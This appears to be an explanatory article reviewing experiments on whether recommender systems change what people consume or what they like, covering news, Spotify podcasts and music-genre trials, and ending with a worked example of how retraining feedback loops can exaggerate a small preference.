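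Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content and adjusted their feeds based on their reaction to the reminder. On this reading, these users already liked celebrity content, but an analyst who saw only the plays would record a lasting change of taste beginning in the first week of May.

The randomisation makes it fairly certain that the campaign changed behaviour, but the reason for the change is less certain. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later may have received more gaming videos simply because they were watching at night. The researchers also expected celebrity recommendations to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

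The effect is also surprisingly large for a single short video. Luo and colleagues estimate that seeing a reminder because of the boost raised night-time use by 93 per cent. But they calculated this percentage from an average that includes people who never open the app at night. The boost reached only night-time users, so their use probably rose by a smaller percentage.

### Podcasts, news and variety

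*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, some saw ten podcasts chosen based on their music listening history, and the others saw the ten most popular among people of their age, gender and country. Personalised suggestions raised the number of podcast plays by 28.9 per cent.

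Personalised suggestions also narrowed individual listeners' choices. The researchers measured variety by Shannon entropy, −Σ s_k ln s_k, where s_k is the share of a listener's plays in category k. It is zero if all plays fall into one category and rises as they spread out. Among people who played any podcast, entropy was 11.5 per cent lower with personalised suggestions, while differences between listeners grew by 6.0 per cent. Part of the fall in variety could arise because personalisation drew in different people, but the researchers also estimated a fall among those who would have played a podcast either way.

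The experiment changed only one shelf on the app's home page, yet plays that started elsewhere in the app rose by 10.5 per cent, and their variety fell by 3.3 per cent. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect what people look for on their own. A simpler possible explanation is that listeners were continuing podcasts they had found on the shelf, which disappeared once they had played or followed a podcast. Someone who found a crime series there would have to go elsewhere for later episodes, and playing them would not mean that she had come to like crime podcasts in general.

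Other experiments have produced mixed results. Holtz and colleagues cite a study of a news site by Claussen and colleagues (2019), in which personalisation narrowed what each person read, even in sections that were not personalised. In a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), recommendations left the variety of individual users' choices unchanged or slightly increased it, but made users more alike. The studies used different algorithms and measures of variety, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

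Holtz and colleagues also describe a non-randomised study of Spotify by Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020). Listeners who played more varied music over time also relied less on algorithmic recommendations. This could mean that recommendations narrow people's listening, or that people who develop broader interests start searching for music themselves.

### Introducing people to a new genre

Researchers can find out whether exposure changes liking by asking people directly. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little about electronic music or didn't much like it. Participants listened as usual for four weeks, heard a mix of electronic music every weekday for the next four, and then had four weeks without the mixes. A randomly chosen half heard a more diverse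 selection than the rest.

Diverse recommendations made people more open to electronic music, and exposure weakened both their positive and negative associations with it. Questionnaires measured attitudes separately from plays, so they give more direct evidence of a change in liking than a log could. However, everyone heard electronic music, so the random comparison tests the effect of variety, not the effect of hearing the music at all. Paid participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find.

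Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, followed more than 300 Spotify users for six weeks. Each user chose a genre to explore and received a starting playlist that was either close to their existing taste or typical of the genre. The type of playlist influenced how personalised they wanted the next one to be, but the effect faded in later sessions. Over the six weeks, the users' most-played tracks moved "somewhat closer" to the chosen genre. Some of this movement may come from plays of the playlists that the study's tool saved to their accounts. They had also chosen the genre themselves, so they may have moved towards it even without the playlists.

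A smaller trial suggests that people come to like an unfamiliar genre more when a service introduces it gradually. Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, gave people 120 songs in six steps over up to 14 days. One group heard songs from an unfamiliar genre from the start, and two others moved towards it gradually. At the end, the gradual groups rated their affinity for the genre at 4.87 out of 7, compared with 1.94 in the first group. They also liked 34 per cent of the songs they received from it, compared with 12 per cent in the first group.

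The first group heard the most music from the new genre and ended up liking it least. This is evidence against the simplest version of mere exposure, in which people like something more as they encounter it more. Operant conditioning through repeated disappointment would fit the result better. But only 21 people completed the trial, six of them in that group, and some participants worked for the music video company that supplied the data.

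### Changing choices or changing tastes

Strong evidence, including results from both large experiments, shows that recommenders change what people consume. Sometimes they mainly change where people click, as on the Google News homepage. Matching items to users better can also look like growing enthusiasm, as it may have on Netflix after 2004.

The evidence that recommenders change what people like is weaker, because it comes mainly from small trials with volunteers, several of whom had asked to explore something new. It is still hard to dismiss, because most people can't come to love a genre they have never heard, and the laboratory experiments show that familiarity can increase liking. Recommendations probably do change some tastes, especially for unfamiliar things, but nobody has established how large or lasting the effect is in everyday use.

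A better experiment would give two random groups different recommendations for several months, then show both the same randomly selected items. Any difference in what they chose would then have to come from the people, not the page. Repeating the test months later would show whether they returned to their old preferences. In the experiments above, either the page continued to differ between groups or the researchers relied on what people said about themselves. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists platform policies and short observation periods among the obstacles to studies with real users. Simulations can run for any length of time, but their results depend on their assumptions.

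### How influence passes into the next model

Retraining can make a small preference look strong. Suppose Nadia always clicks on 12 per cent of the science articles she sees and 10 per cent of the cookery articles, and the page starts with equal numbers of each. Every month the magazine retrains its recommender, which then sets each topic's share of the page to its share of her clicks the month before.

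Each retraining multiplies the ratio of science to cookery on the page by 12/10, or 1.2. Science fills 75 per cent of the page after six months and 90 per cent after twelve. Her clicks seem to show a growing interest in science, although her preferences have not changed.

If she liked both topics equally, the ratio of the two on the page would stay the same. If a one-month promotion raised cookery to 70 per cent of the page, it would stay there indefinitely, because her clicks would always be split between the topics in the same proportion as the page.

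The magazine could avoid this by dividing clicks by the number of articles she saw, which gives 12 and 10 per cent every month. But once cookery falls to 10 per cent of a 200-article page, she sees 20 cookery articles a month and clicks on about two. If her interest in cookery then doubled, the magazine would need many months to notice. Luo and colleagues describe this as feedback that censors itself, because a system collects the least data about the things it rarely shows. Filling a few places on the page at random would provide better data but lose some clicks.

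The same loop can exaggerate how quickly a frozen model loses accuracy. Suppose a researcher tests a model from March on the magazine's clicks from June. Nadia could click only on articles the June model put on her page. The March model might have recommended others that she would have enjoyed just as much, but the log contains no clicks on them, so the test counts them as mistakes. A live test avoids this bias by showing a random group of readers the March model's recommendations.
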